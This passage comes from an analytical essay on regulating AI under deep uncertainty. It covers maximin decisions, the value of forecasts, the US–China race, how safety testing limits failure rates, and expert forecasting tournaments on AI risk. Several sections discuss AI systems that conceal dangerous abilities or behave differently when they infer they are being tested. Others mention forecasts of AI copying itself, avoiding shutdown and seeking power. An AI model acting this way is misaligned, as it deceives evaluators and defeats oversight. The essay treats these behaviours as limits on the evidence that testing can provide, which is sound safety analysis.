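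A regulator that knew the state would restrict in one and permit in the other, so its payoff would never fall below 0. Perfect information is therefore worth 100 to a regulator that must choose a single option, and about 47.6 to one that can use a lottery. Perfect information was worth nothing when the regulator had the same credal set and a safe option.

Forecast A also becomes valuable. Permitting only after a clear verdict has an expected value of −10 if the system is dangerous and −1 if a rival would deploy first. The forecast is therefore worth 90 without lotteries and about 38 with them.

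A regulator may ignore forecast A even if restriction is not perfectly safe. Following the forecast risks an expected loss of 10, so a regulator that cannot use a lottery will ignore it as long as restriction never loses more than 10. Above 10, each extra unit that restriction could lose adds one unit to the forecast's value, until restriction is as bad as permission.

### Why information can seem worth more than any prior would justify

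In this example, a regulator with a single prior would pay the most for perfect information, about 52.4, if it put the probability of danger at about 52%. The maximin regulator without a lottery would pay up to 100. Iskandar proves that the value of perfect information under maximin never falls below its lowest value under a single prior in the set, but can exceed its highest.

The proof uses two options and two states. Each option gains 1 in a different state and loses 1 in the other. If one state has probability x, perfect information is worth 1 − |2x − 1|, which is never more than 1. Under maximin with every prior allowed, each option guarantees −1 and perfect information guarantees 1, so the information is worth 2.

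The excess arises because a maximin decision-maker judges each option by the prior that is worst for it. Each option is then worth −1, although no single prior makes both worth −1. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them guarantees 0 instead, and the value of perfect information falls to 1. Iskandar shows that lotteries always remove the excess. When lotteries are allowed, the best guaranteed value equals the value of the best option under some single prior, and perfect information is worth at least as much under that prior as under maximin.

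Part of the 100 is therefore the value of a lottery. If the regulator's "forecast" were a fair coin toss, permitting on heads and restricting on tails would guarantee −50, so the toss would be worth 50. The figure of 47.6 better measures what the information itself adds. Iskandar leaves lotteries out because health services often cannot assign treatments at random. A regulator that refuses to decide public safety by lottery is in a similar position, and its valuations will overstate how much it can learn.

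### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

A precautionary rule may give no answer if restricting AI is also dangerous. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) made this objection to strong versions of the principle, which forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk.

The maximin regulator without a lottery is close to this position, because permission and restriction tie at −100. A 1% change in either estimated loss would break the tie, and nobody can estimate such losses that precisely. The regulator would restrict if the rival could cause a loss of 99 and permit if it could cause a loss of 101, however improbable most experts thought either catastrophe was.

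In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive under four conditions. In two of them, the worst cases are so bad or so probable that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also favour eliminating them. The other two are that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and that nobody can assign probabilities at all. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein (2024) adds that serious problems arise if eliminating the worst case imposes high risks and costs, gives up large benefits or "miracles", or creates uncertain new risks.

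Maximin can take account of a new risk, as the table shows, but it may ignore a large benefit lost through restriction. If a harmless system were worth 1,000 instead of 10 and restriction were still worth 0, a regulator that allowed every prior would still restrict. With a p-max of 0.5, it would permit the system once the benefit exceeded 100, so a forecast of the benefits could change its decision. The result also depends on whether the regulator counts undiscovered cures as losses from restriction, as in the earlier example where restricting a harmless system was worth −20.

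The philosopher Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* offers the best reply for defenders of precaution. Steel first rejects several easier replies. Some defenders require a minimum of evidence before a threat counts, but the harms of the precaution may meet that minimum too. Others say that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, but a regulation is an action, so the duty to avoid harm also covers any harm it does.

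Steel proposes two requirements instead. Consistency means that if a version of the principle justifies a precaution, it must not also condemn it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. A rule against anything that might lead to catastrophe fails the consistency requirement in the two-catastrophe example, because it condemns both options. A rule that requires some scientific evidence of catastrophe could justify restriction if the evidence that AI is dangerous met the standard and the evidence about the rival did not.

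This seems the right way to handle a rival under maximin too. A regulator that admits a 50% prior for an AI catastrophe on a few experts' judgement cannot consistently exclude an equally well-supported fear about China. But consistency also requires a clear idea of what counts as a catastrophe. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* points out that Steel treats severe harm to millions of people from climate change as catastrophic, but not a carbon tax that reduces world output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050. It asks how to compare health catastrophes with economic ones. Comparing human extinction with world domination by an authoritarian state is at least as difficult.

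Tokson, who recommends maximin for AI, concedes that a regulation could be unjustified if policymakers thought the uncertain benefits it would prevent outweighed the uncertain harms. This is reasonable, but weighing benefits against harms requires more than comparing worst cases.

### What would happen if one country stopped?

American politicians and AI companies often warn about China. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's claim that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that democracies must lead in AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants slower progress but warns that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that in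 December 2026 Amodei backed a pause only if it was global and verifiable and included China.

There is good evidence that China would catch up if the United States stopped completely for a year or more. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, estimates the American lead in AI research and development at a few months. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim forecast in 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States would still have more and better chips.

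The argument that merely slowing down would lose the lead is much weaker. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. On those figures, the American company could match its rival's speed with about 29% of its computing power. Parrack calls the analysis preliminary, and it assumes that American companies would keep deploying AI while they slowed research. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%.

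The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

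China might also be less reckless than the argument assumes. Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026) describes Chinese requirements for algorithm filings, safety assessments and labels on AI-generated content. These rules count against the assumption that China would ignore safety altogether, though they do not show that it would join a pause. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments remove safeguards because they fear a rival and believe dominance will make them secure, but that security requires stronger regulation.

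The benefits of AI are as hard to forecast as its dangers. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei's company would profit from the technology, but delay would still harm anyone in his father's position.

The regulator may also have more options than the table lists. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. If a slower release with better safeguards would lose at most 20 in either state, a maximin regulator would choose it. Perfect information would then be worth only 20, because the regulator would again have a fairly safe option.

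### Which forecasts become valuable

The two-catastrophe table leaves out the case where the technology is dangerous and a rival is also close. The example below includes it. The probability of danger ranges from 0.01 to 0.5, as before, and the probability that a rival is close enough to overtake ranges from 0 to 0.5. Danger and the rival's position are independent. Permission has the same payoffs as before, while restriction is worth 0 if the rival is far behind and −100 if it is close.

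Without information, the worst expected value is −45 for permission and −50 for restriction, so the regulator now permits. It has reversed its decision because it fears the rival, although its view of the danger has not changed.

| Information | Best worst-case value | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| None | −45 | – |
| Forecast A | −25.5 | 19.5 |
| Whether the rival is close | −22.5 | 22.5 |
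| Forecast A and whether the rival is close | −22.5 | 22.5 |
| Whether the system is dangerous | −20 | 25 |

A reliable estimate of the rival's lag is worth more here than forecast A, and makes forecast A worthless again. If the rival is far behind, restriction is safe and the regulator ignores the forecast for the same reason as before. If the rival is close, permission is at least as good as restriction whether or not the system is dangerous. Forecasts of danger therefore matter most to a regulator that does not know whether the rival is close.

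Extreme pessimism about the rival can also make evidence worthless. If the credal set includes certainty that the rival is close, every value in the right-hand column falls to zero. Similarly, if the two-catastrophe example had another state in which both options lose 100, with no limit on that state's probability, the value of perfect information would fall from 100 to zero. Evidence that limited the state's probability to 20% would raise the value to 80.

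A pause helps only if it lasts long enough to make AI safer and ends before a rival catches up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Both periods are longer than a lead of a few months, so on either estimate a complete halt by the United States alone would not be safe. Lifland would still pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

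Regulators can also use estimates of delay to distinguish useful restrictions from nearly useless ones. One proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successors. Lifland projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by six weeks, while continuing other research, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from one group's model, and the waiting-period estimates are very uncertain, but a difference that large could change which measure a regulator chose.

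However, it is hard to guarantee that a rival will stay behind. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights, the numerical values that training produces. A maximin regulator that considers this possible will gain little from comparisons of published models, because its worst case is a rival that has already caught up. It would learn more from tests of whether companies can keep their weights secure. A treaty would depend less on the lag if each country could detect cheating, so evidence about whether inspectors could find a secret training run would also be valuable.

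## What kinds of evidence can rule out a pessimistic prior?

A maximin regulator that restricts because of its most pessimistic prior will change its policy only when evidence overcomes that prior. To judge whether a piece of evidence can do so, the regulator needs the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the pessimistic hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A low probability under the pessimistic hypothesis is not enough, because any long list of test results is improbable in its details.

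Probability-shifting evidence makes a hypothesis less likely, but could easily have appeared even if the hypothesis were true. One clear verdict from forecast A is an example, because a tenth of dangerous systems also receive one. Possibility-excluding evidence could not, or almost could not, have appeared if the hypothesis were true. The difference is one of degree, and where the line falls depends on the likelihood ratio the regulator requires. In the regulator's example, that ratio is 10 if p-max is 0.5 and 990 if p-max is 0.99. A result with a ratio of 100 would therefore be enough for a regulator with a p-max of 0.5, but would leave one with a p-max of 0.99 with a probability of danger of about 50%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same kind of threshold for tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour.

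If a share s of the danger would have produced the same evidence as harmlessness, the likelihood ratio in favor of harmlessness is at most 1/s. This limit applies to opinion polls, proofs and inspections as well as to tests.

### Averaged expert opinion

Suppose four experts each put the probability of danger at 10%. If they all started at 50% and each learned something different that lowered the figure, the probability given all their evidence is about 0.015%. If they all started at 10% and learned nothing, it stays at 10%. If they all started at 1% and each found separate grounds for concern, it is about 99%. The average is 10% in all three cases, so a regulator that sees only the average cannot tell which of these probabilities is right.

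*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) proves a related result about people who see experts' forecasts but not how the experts formed them. As the number of experts grows, no method of combining the forecasts can guarantee a better result than always answering 50%, when results are compared with those of someone who knows how the experts formed their forecasts. This is true even if the experts' information is independent. But the theorem is about very large groups, and its bound is almost uninformative for a group of a thousand.

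A more ordinary problem is that experts share information. In the model of *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), many independent experts together come close to certainty, but any number of experts who repeat one another are no more accurate than one. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. In a standard model with normally distributed errors, if the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, all the experts together are as informative as fewer than two independent ones. Even if each expert's opinion were as informative as a clear verdict from forecast A, their combined likelihood ratio would then be at most about 81.

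AI researchers read many of the same papers and use many of the same systems, so their forecasts are likely to be substantially correlated. An average of expert forecasts can rule out a pessimistic prior only if the regulator knows that the experts have separate evidence and would have noticed the danger if it were real.

### Trials without failure

Counting trials makes the assumptions easier to see. Suppose that a dangerous system fails at least once in 10,000 trials on average, that a harmless one never fails, and that the trials are independent. If the system is dangerous, the probability of n trials without a failure is at most

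(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

A likelihood ratio of 990 requires this probability to be below 1/990, which takes about 69,000 clean trials. The number depends on both the regulator's prior and the lowest failure rate that a dangerous system could have:

| Lowest failure rate if dangerous | p-max 0.5 (ratio 10) | p-max 0.9 (ratio 90) | p-max 0.99 (ratio 990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 4,500 | 6,900 |
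| 1 in 10,000 | 23,000 | 45,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 million | 4.5 million | 6.9 million |

Raising p-max from 0.5 to 0.99 only triples the number of trials needed, because each clean trial multiplies the likelihood ratio by the same amount. Assuming that dangerous systems fail a hundred times less often raises the number a hundredfold. A regulator can therefore satisfy an extreme pessimist with a fairly small increase in testing if everyone agrees on how often dangerous systems fail, but it cannot satisfy someone who thinks a dangerous system might fail arbitrarily rarely.

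The number of clean trials needed also rises if acceptable systems sometimes fail. Kaur compares an unacceptable failure rate with an acceptable rate half as high. If those rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, it takes about 138,000 clean trials to reach a likelihood ratio of 990 in favor of the acceptable rate.

Trials are often not independent, because test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a system that handles one of them well will probably handle the rest. Kaur gives a standard correction, which is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 69,000 trials are equivalent to about 20,000 independent ones. The likelihood ratio then falls from 990 to roughly 8, which is too low even for the regulator with a p-max of 0.5.

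Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence with fewer trials. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that provokes harm from 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 9, the same as a clear verdict from forecast A, and four independent campaigns are enough to bring the combined ratio above 990. But if testers can also provoke harm from 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio is only 1.5 and they need 18 campaigns. A high success rate against dangerous systems is therefore a sign of a good test only if the testers usually fail against acceptable ones. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the testers adapt each prompt to the last answer.

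To use a published result of zero failures, a regulator needs to know how many trials there were, how the testers chose them and what they counted as a failure. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% might be a rounded figure.

### The worst prior that fits what is known

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear plants, can run many trials but also rarely have grounds for a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only the part they can defend, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. It then finds the prior, among those consistent with this statement, that gives the safety claim the least support after the trials. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*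 (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes the consistent priors as a credal set and the method as a special case of maximin with two options, accept and reject.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues apply the method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose engineers aim for a car a hundred times safer, and an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that they have succeeded. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly on the target and the other 10% on a rate just above the human one. Moving the 10% to a higher rate would make a clean record less probable for an unsafe car, so the record would be stronger evidence that the car is safe.

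An assessor who starts 90% confident that the car meets the engineers' safety target needs a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver, which takes 69 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs a ratio of 171, or 476 million miles. A conventional statistical test, which uses no prior, requires 275 million. Neither assessor could ever conclude that the car is safer than the engineers' target, because their stated beliefs are consistent with a prior that rules out anything safer.

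The method also shows how much apparent confidence can come from the shape of a prior. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor wants 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 tasks. With a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, 4,602 trials without a failure are enough. A more cautious assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000. Under the worst prior consistent with those probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 failure-free trials.

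In another case that Salako and Muhammad discuss, the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults at all and otherwise allows any failure rate. This case doesn't require a minimum failure rate. For example, a regulator might give only a 1% chance to a system being free of dangerous faults, and permit it if the chance of a failure in later use is below 1/11. Even under the worst such prior, about 27 clean trials for each later use are enough, because a fault too rare to show up in the trials is also unlikely to show up in a much smaller number of uses.

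This is an attractive answer to belief inertia, but a widely used system would need an enormous number of trials. For a billion later uses, the developer would need 27 billion trials. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) mentions a staged alternative called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation at each stage supports a larger claim at the next. Under the regulator's figures above, each stage could extend the existing record of safe operation by about 4%. Staging makes sense if an early failure would be small enough to survive and visible enough to record.

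The method is conservative only about what it leaves unspecified. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that even cautious use of crude records can lead to dangerous optimism, for example when a log counts failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. In their 2025 paper, they also note that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the same conservative approach to trials that may be correlated.

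### When more of the same data cannot help

Some uncertainty remains however many trials there are, which econometricians call an identification problem. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, illustrate it with an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted answered, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who did not answer, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Contacting ten times as many people would not narrow this range if the same proportion answered.

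Only a different kind of data or an added assumption can narrow the range. Pollsters usually assume that people who don't answer resemble those who do, which reduces the range to a single figure. A weaker assumption, that support in the two groups differs by at most 5 percentage points, would give a range from about 49.5% to 59.3%. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but less reason to believe them, a trade-off described by Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

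In safety testing, the tested situations are like the people who answered, and the situations that arise only in use are like those who did not. Kaur notes that a clean test record puts no limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption that connects the two. One such assumption is that a system fails at most ten times as often in use as in tests. A dangerous system that fails once in 10,000 uses would then fail at least once per 100,000 trials on average, so the regulator with a p-max of 0.99 would need about 690,000 clean trials instead of 69,000.

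Hidden danger is an identification problem because trials can't reveal it, and even a small share of it limits the evidence from clean trials. If it makes up 1% of the prior probability of danger, and the other 99% would show up once in 10,000 trials on average, then 69,000 clean trials give a likelihood ratio of about 91 in favor of safety. With no hidden danger, the ratio would be about 990. With it, no number of trials could raise the ratio above 100.

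Varying the tests may not solve the problem either. Kaur considers a model that uses the same strategy whenever it infers it is being tested. All its test results then depend on that strategy, so many tests may reveal little more than a few would. Santos-Grueiro argues that evaluators need more than a system's inputs and outputs to distinguish systems that behave identically in tests.

### Inability, proofs and inspection

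One way to avoid the problem is to show that a system lacks a dangerous ability. The regulator then doesn't need to know the system's aims to rule out a catastrophe that requires that ability. This assumes that testers have seen the best the system can do. If a tenth of dangerous systems could conceal the ability, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 10, however many tasks the system failed.

One reproducible success shows that a system has an ability, but repeated failures show only that these testers did not find it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers observe as only a lower limit on the harm a model could do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the same objection to DeepMind's claim that dangerous abilities were absent, because the evaluations observed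 behaviour only on particular tasks. A finding of inability also can no longer be relied on if somebody gives the system better tools or further training. Even so, when a system is far from having an ability, it is probably easier to establish that it lacks the ability than that it has good intentions.

A mathematical proof comes closest to excluding a possibility completely. If a computer has checked a proof that a program never sends data outside a certain network, the program as specified cannot do so. But the specification may not match the world. The hardware might behave in ways the proof leaves out, or the system might do harm by persuading a person inside the network. If 1% of the danger lies outside the specification, the proof's likelihood ratio is at most 100.

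Proofs are most useful when they describe something simple. Zhao and colleagues observed that engineers could not prove that the machine-learning parts of a driverless car were correct, but could verify a simpler subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. In their example, confidence of this kind reduced the test mileage from 476 million miles to 69 million. An AI developer could similarly try to verify a mechanism that limits what a model can access, without proving anything about the model's aims.

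Understanding a system's internal workings would address hidden danger more directly. If researchers could identify the mechanism that makes a model behave differently under test, they could find it even when the model behaved well. This assumes that inspection detects dangerous mechanisms whether or not they affect test results, and that it works on mechanisms that arise by accident as well as on those researchers plant to try it out. Kaur leaves calculating a ceiling for this kind of evidence to future work. Without one, a regulator can treat an inspection as a reason for more confidence but has little basis for assigning it a ratio of 990.

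### When a predicted date passes

The failure of a dated prediction rules out only hypotheses that gave the event a high probability by that date. If a hypothesis gave a catastrophe a 50% chance by the end of a certain year, and the year ends without one, the likelihood ratio against the hypothesis is 2. A ratio of 10 requires a hypothesis that gave the event a 90% chance, and a ratio of 990 requires about 99.9%. Someone who expects disaster only when AI reaches a certain level of ability has made no prediction about dates, so a delay in reaching that level is not evidence against their view.

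A period without a catastrophe is especially weak evidence of safety when the danger comes late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed, the period carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, but three-quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months. The first 15 months would pass without a catastrophe about 71% of the time, so surviving them would favor a hypothesis of no danger over this model by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

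### What a regulator must exclude before making a promise

Gan uses this scenario to ask what evidence a regulator needs before it can guarantee two things. One is a ceiling of 0.0492 on the monthly hazard of catastrophe, equivalent to a probability of about 4.8% a month. The other is a deadline, under which no advance in capability comes more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival catch up.

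Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in terms of catastrophe risk. Gan scales productivity so that 1 is the value fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. At that value, a month of research at the usual level of effort reduces all later hazards by 8.3%. Worst-case reasoning here applies to productivity instead of danger, because the regulator has to choose its policy before learning the true value, and a guarantee must hold at every value the regulator cannot rule out.

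The calculation also assumes that developers divide computing power among the same three uses as in Gan's other model (customers, capability research and safety research), and that the supply doubles every six months, unlike in that model. It assumes that what safety researchers learn from early models protects later ones in full, that developers follow the rule, and that the danger ends when the period ends.

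No policy can keep both promises if the productivity of safety research is below about 0.57. Without any safety research, the last model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety research at a productivity of 1, each halving would take about 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months. The period can last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 extra months the deadline allows, so productivity must be at least 17.2/30.

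A productivity of 0.57 might still be too low, because developers also need computing power to build the models. Gan shows that 0.69 is enough for a policy called learn-then-replay to work. Under this policy, developers put all their computing power into safety research for the first year, then follow the original path of development a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and safety research gets the rest. Gan does not establish whether any policy would work at productivities between 0.57 and 0.69.

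| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot exclude | Can it promise both? | Loss of five-year value to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

A regulator that can rule out low productivity doesn't need to prepare for it, so it can withhold less service from customers. If the lower limit on productivity is 0.69, customers receive no services until the period ends at month 30. If the limit is 1, the policy of this type that withholds the least service devotes only the first 7.5 months entirely to safety research, then leaves about 39% of computing power for customers. If productivity is in fact 1, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2% under the policy designed for a limit of 0.69.

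Only evidence about the lower limit of productivity can change what the regulator can guarantee. Suppose it cannot exclude any productivity between 0.5 and 1.5. Learning that productivity might be as high as 3 would not help, nor would a survey that raised most experts' best guess from 0.9 to 1.2. But a study that excluded everything below 0.69 would let the regulator make a guarantee that was previously impossible. Gan treats Amodei's argument that today's models make safety research far more productive as a reason for optimism, but not as a number the regulator can rely on.

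By Gan's formula, six months of safety research at the usual level of effort would reduce later hazards by about 40% if productivity is 1, and by about 30% if it is 0.69. Researchers could easily distinguish these reductions for a common kind of failure, such as careless coding errors. But they cannot count catastrophes, so they would have to assume that the risk of catastrophe falls in the same proportion as the errors. This is another identification problem that a larger study of the same errors would not solve.

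Evidence about whether safety knowledge carries over to stronger models matters for the same reason. If half of that knowledge is lost as capability rises, learn-then-replay needs a productivity above 1. If the regulator cannot rule out a productivity close to zero, it cannot guarantee this ceiling with any deadline.

The percentages in this scenario are judgments, not measurements, though Gan finds that starting from a lower chance of catastrophe doesn't change the required productivities if the ceiling falls in proportion. The ceiling also allows more risk than it appears to, since a hazard that stayed at exactly 0.0492 for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay has a chance of about 8% at a productivity of 0.69, because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of that time.

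## What have forecasts of AI risk and timelines ruled out?

Since 2022, researchers have looked for evidence that could settle the dispute about AI risk. They have asked people who are worried about AI and people who aren't to make forecasts together and to name what would change their minds.

### Two groups that could not persuade each other

The largest of these studies was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The 169 participants were either specialists in a relevant field or superforecasters, meaning generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast threats including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They had four months to discuss these threats and could earn money for persuading other people. The median specialist put the chance that AI causes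 human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor have used the tournament's results to argue that such forecasts are unreliable.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 would lower someone's estimate from 3% to 0.38%. One clear verdict from forecast A would provide slightly stronger evidence than that, but in four months of argument neither side materially changed the other's estimates. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody could soon embarrass them by checking a forecast for 2100. If so, a regulator should not assume that either side held firm because it had strong evidence.

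The medians may also depend on who took part and how the organisers worded the questions. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this.

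The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller study of people chosen because they disagreed, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). For eight weeks in 2023, it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move someone from 20% to 0.12%.

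Participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found should narrow the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of forecasters by about 1.2 points. Another strong question was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

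Such questions do little to narrow disagreement, for a mathematical reason. Someone who updates by conditioning expects the answer to leave their view unchanged on average. So if both sides give each answer the same probability, the average gap between them also stays the same. They can expect an answer to narrow the gap only if they predict different answers. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If people agree about 2030 but disagree about 2100, they will learn little about their disagreement from what happens by 2030.

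Much of the disagreement in the smaller study was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or population collapse. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

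### Which questions carry information

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer should change that probability on average, as a percentage of the change from learning for certain whether extinction would happen.

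| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or movement (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| AI seeks power and developers must try to disable it (by 2050) | 1.59% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms | 0.28% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. With only eight raters, the exact multiple is unreliable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that popular questions are a poor guide to what regulators need to know.

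The scores measure changes in belief, so a question can score well and still be useless to a maximin regulator who would restrict AI whatever the answer. The highest-scoring question would also warn the regulator too late, because the answer that would increase concern is itself a disaster that kills many people.

### What forecasters have learned since

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

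| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four results probably share one cause, faster progress in general. Their combined ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress is therefore likely to be much closer to that of a single result than to the ratio of about 65 to 1 they would give if they were independent. The evidence made slow progress less probable but did not rule it out.

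The tournament's results did even less to settle the dispute about risk. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so a regulator cannot use these scores to exclude either the pessimists' or the sceptics' estimates. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends.

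The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale for the second time in nine months. The experts' average rating rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. These changes are small, but they suggest that watching AI improve can shift sceptical forecasters' views even when argument has not.

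The two groups' forecasts of the speed of progress are now close. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The panel defines AGI strictly, as an affordable system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panellists may still be underestimating the pace. They expected that by the end of 2026, the best model would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. METR had already measured just over three hours before the survey closed in May.

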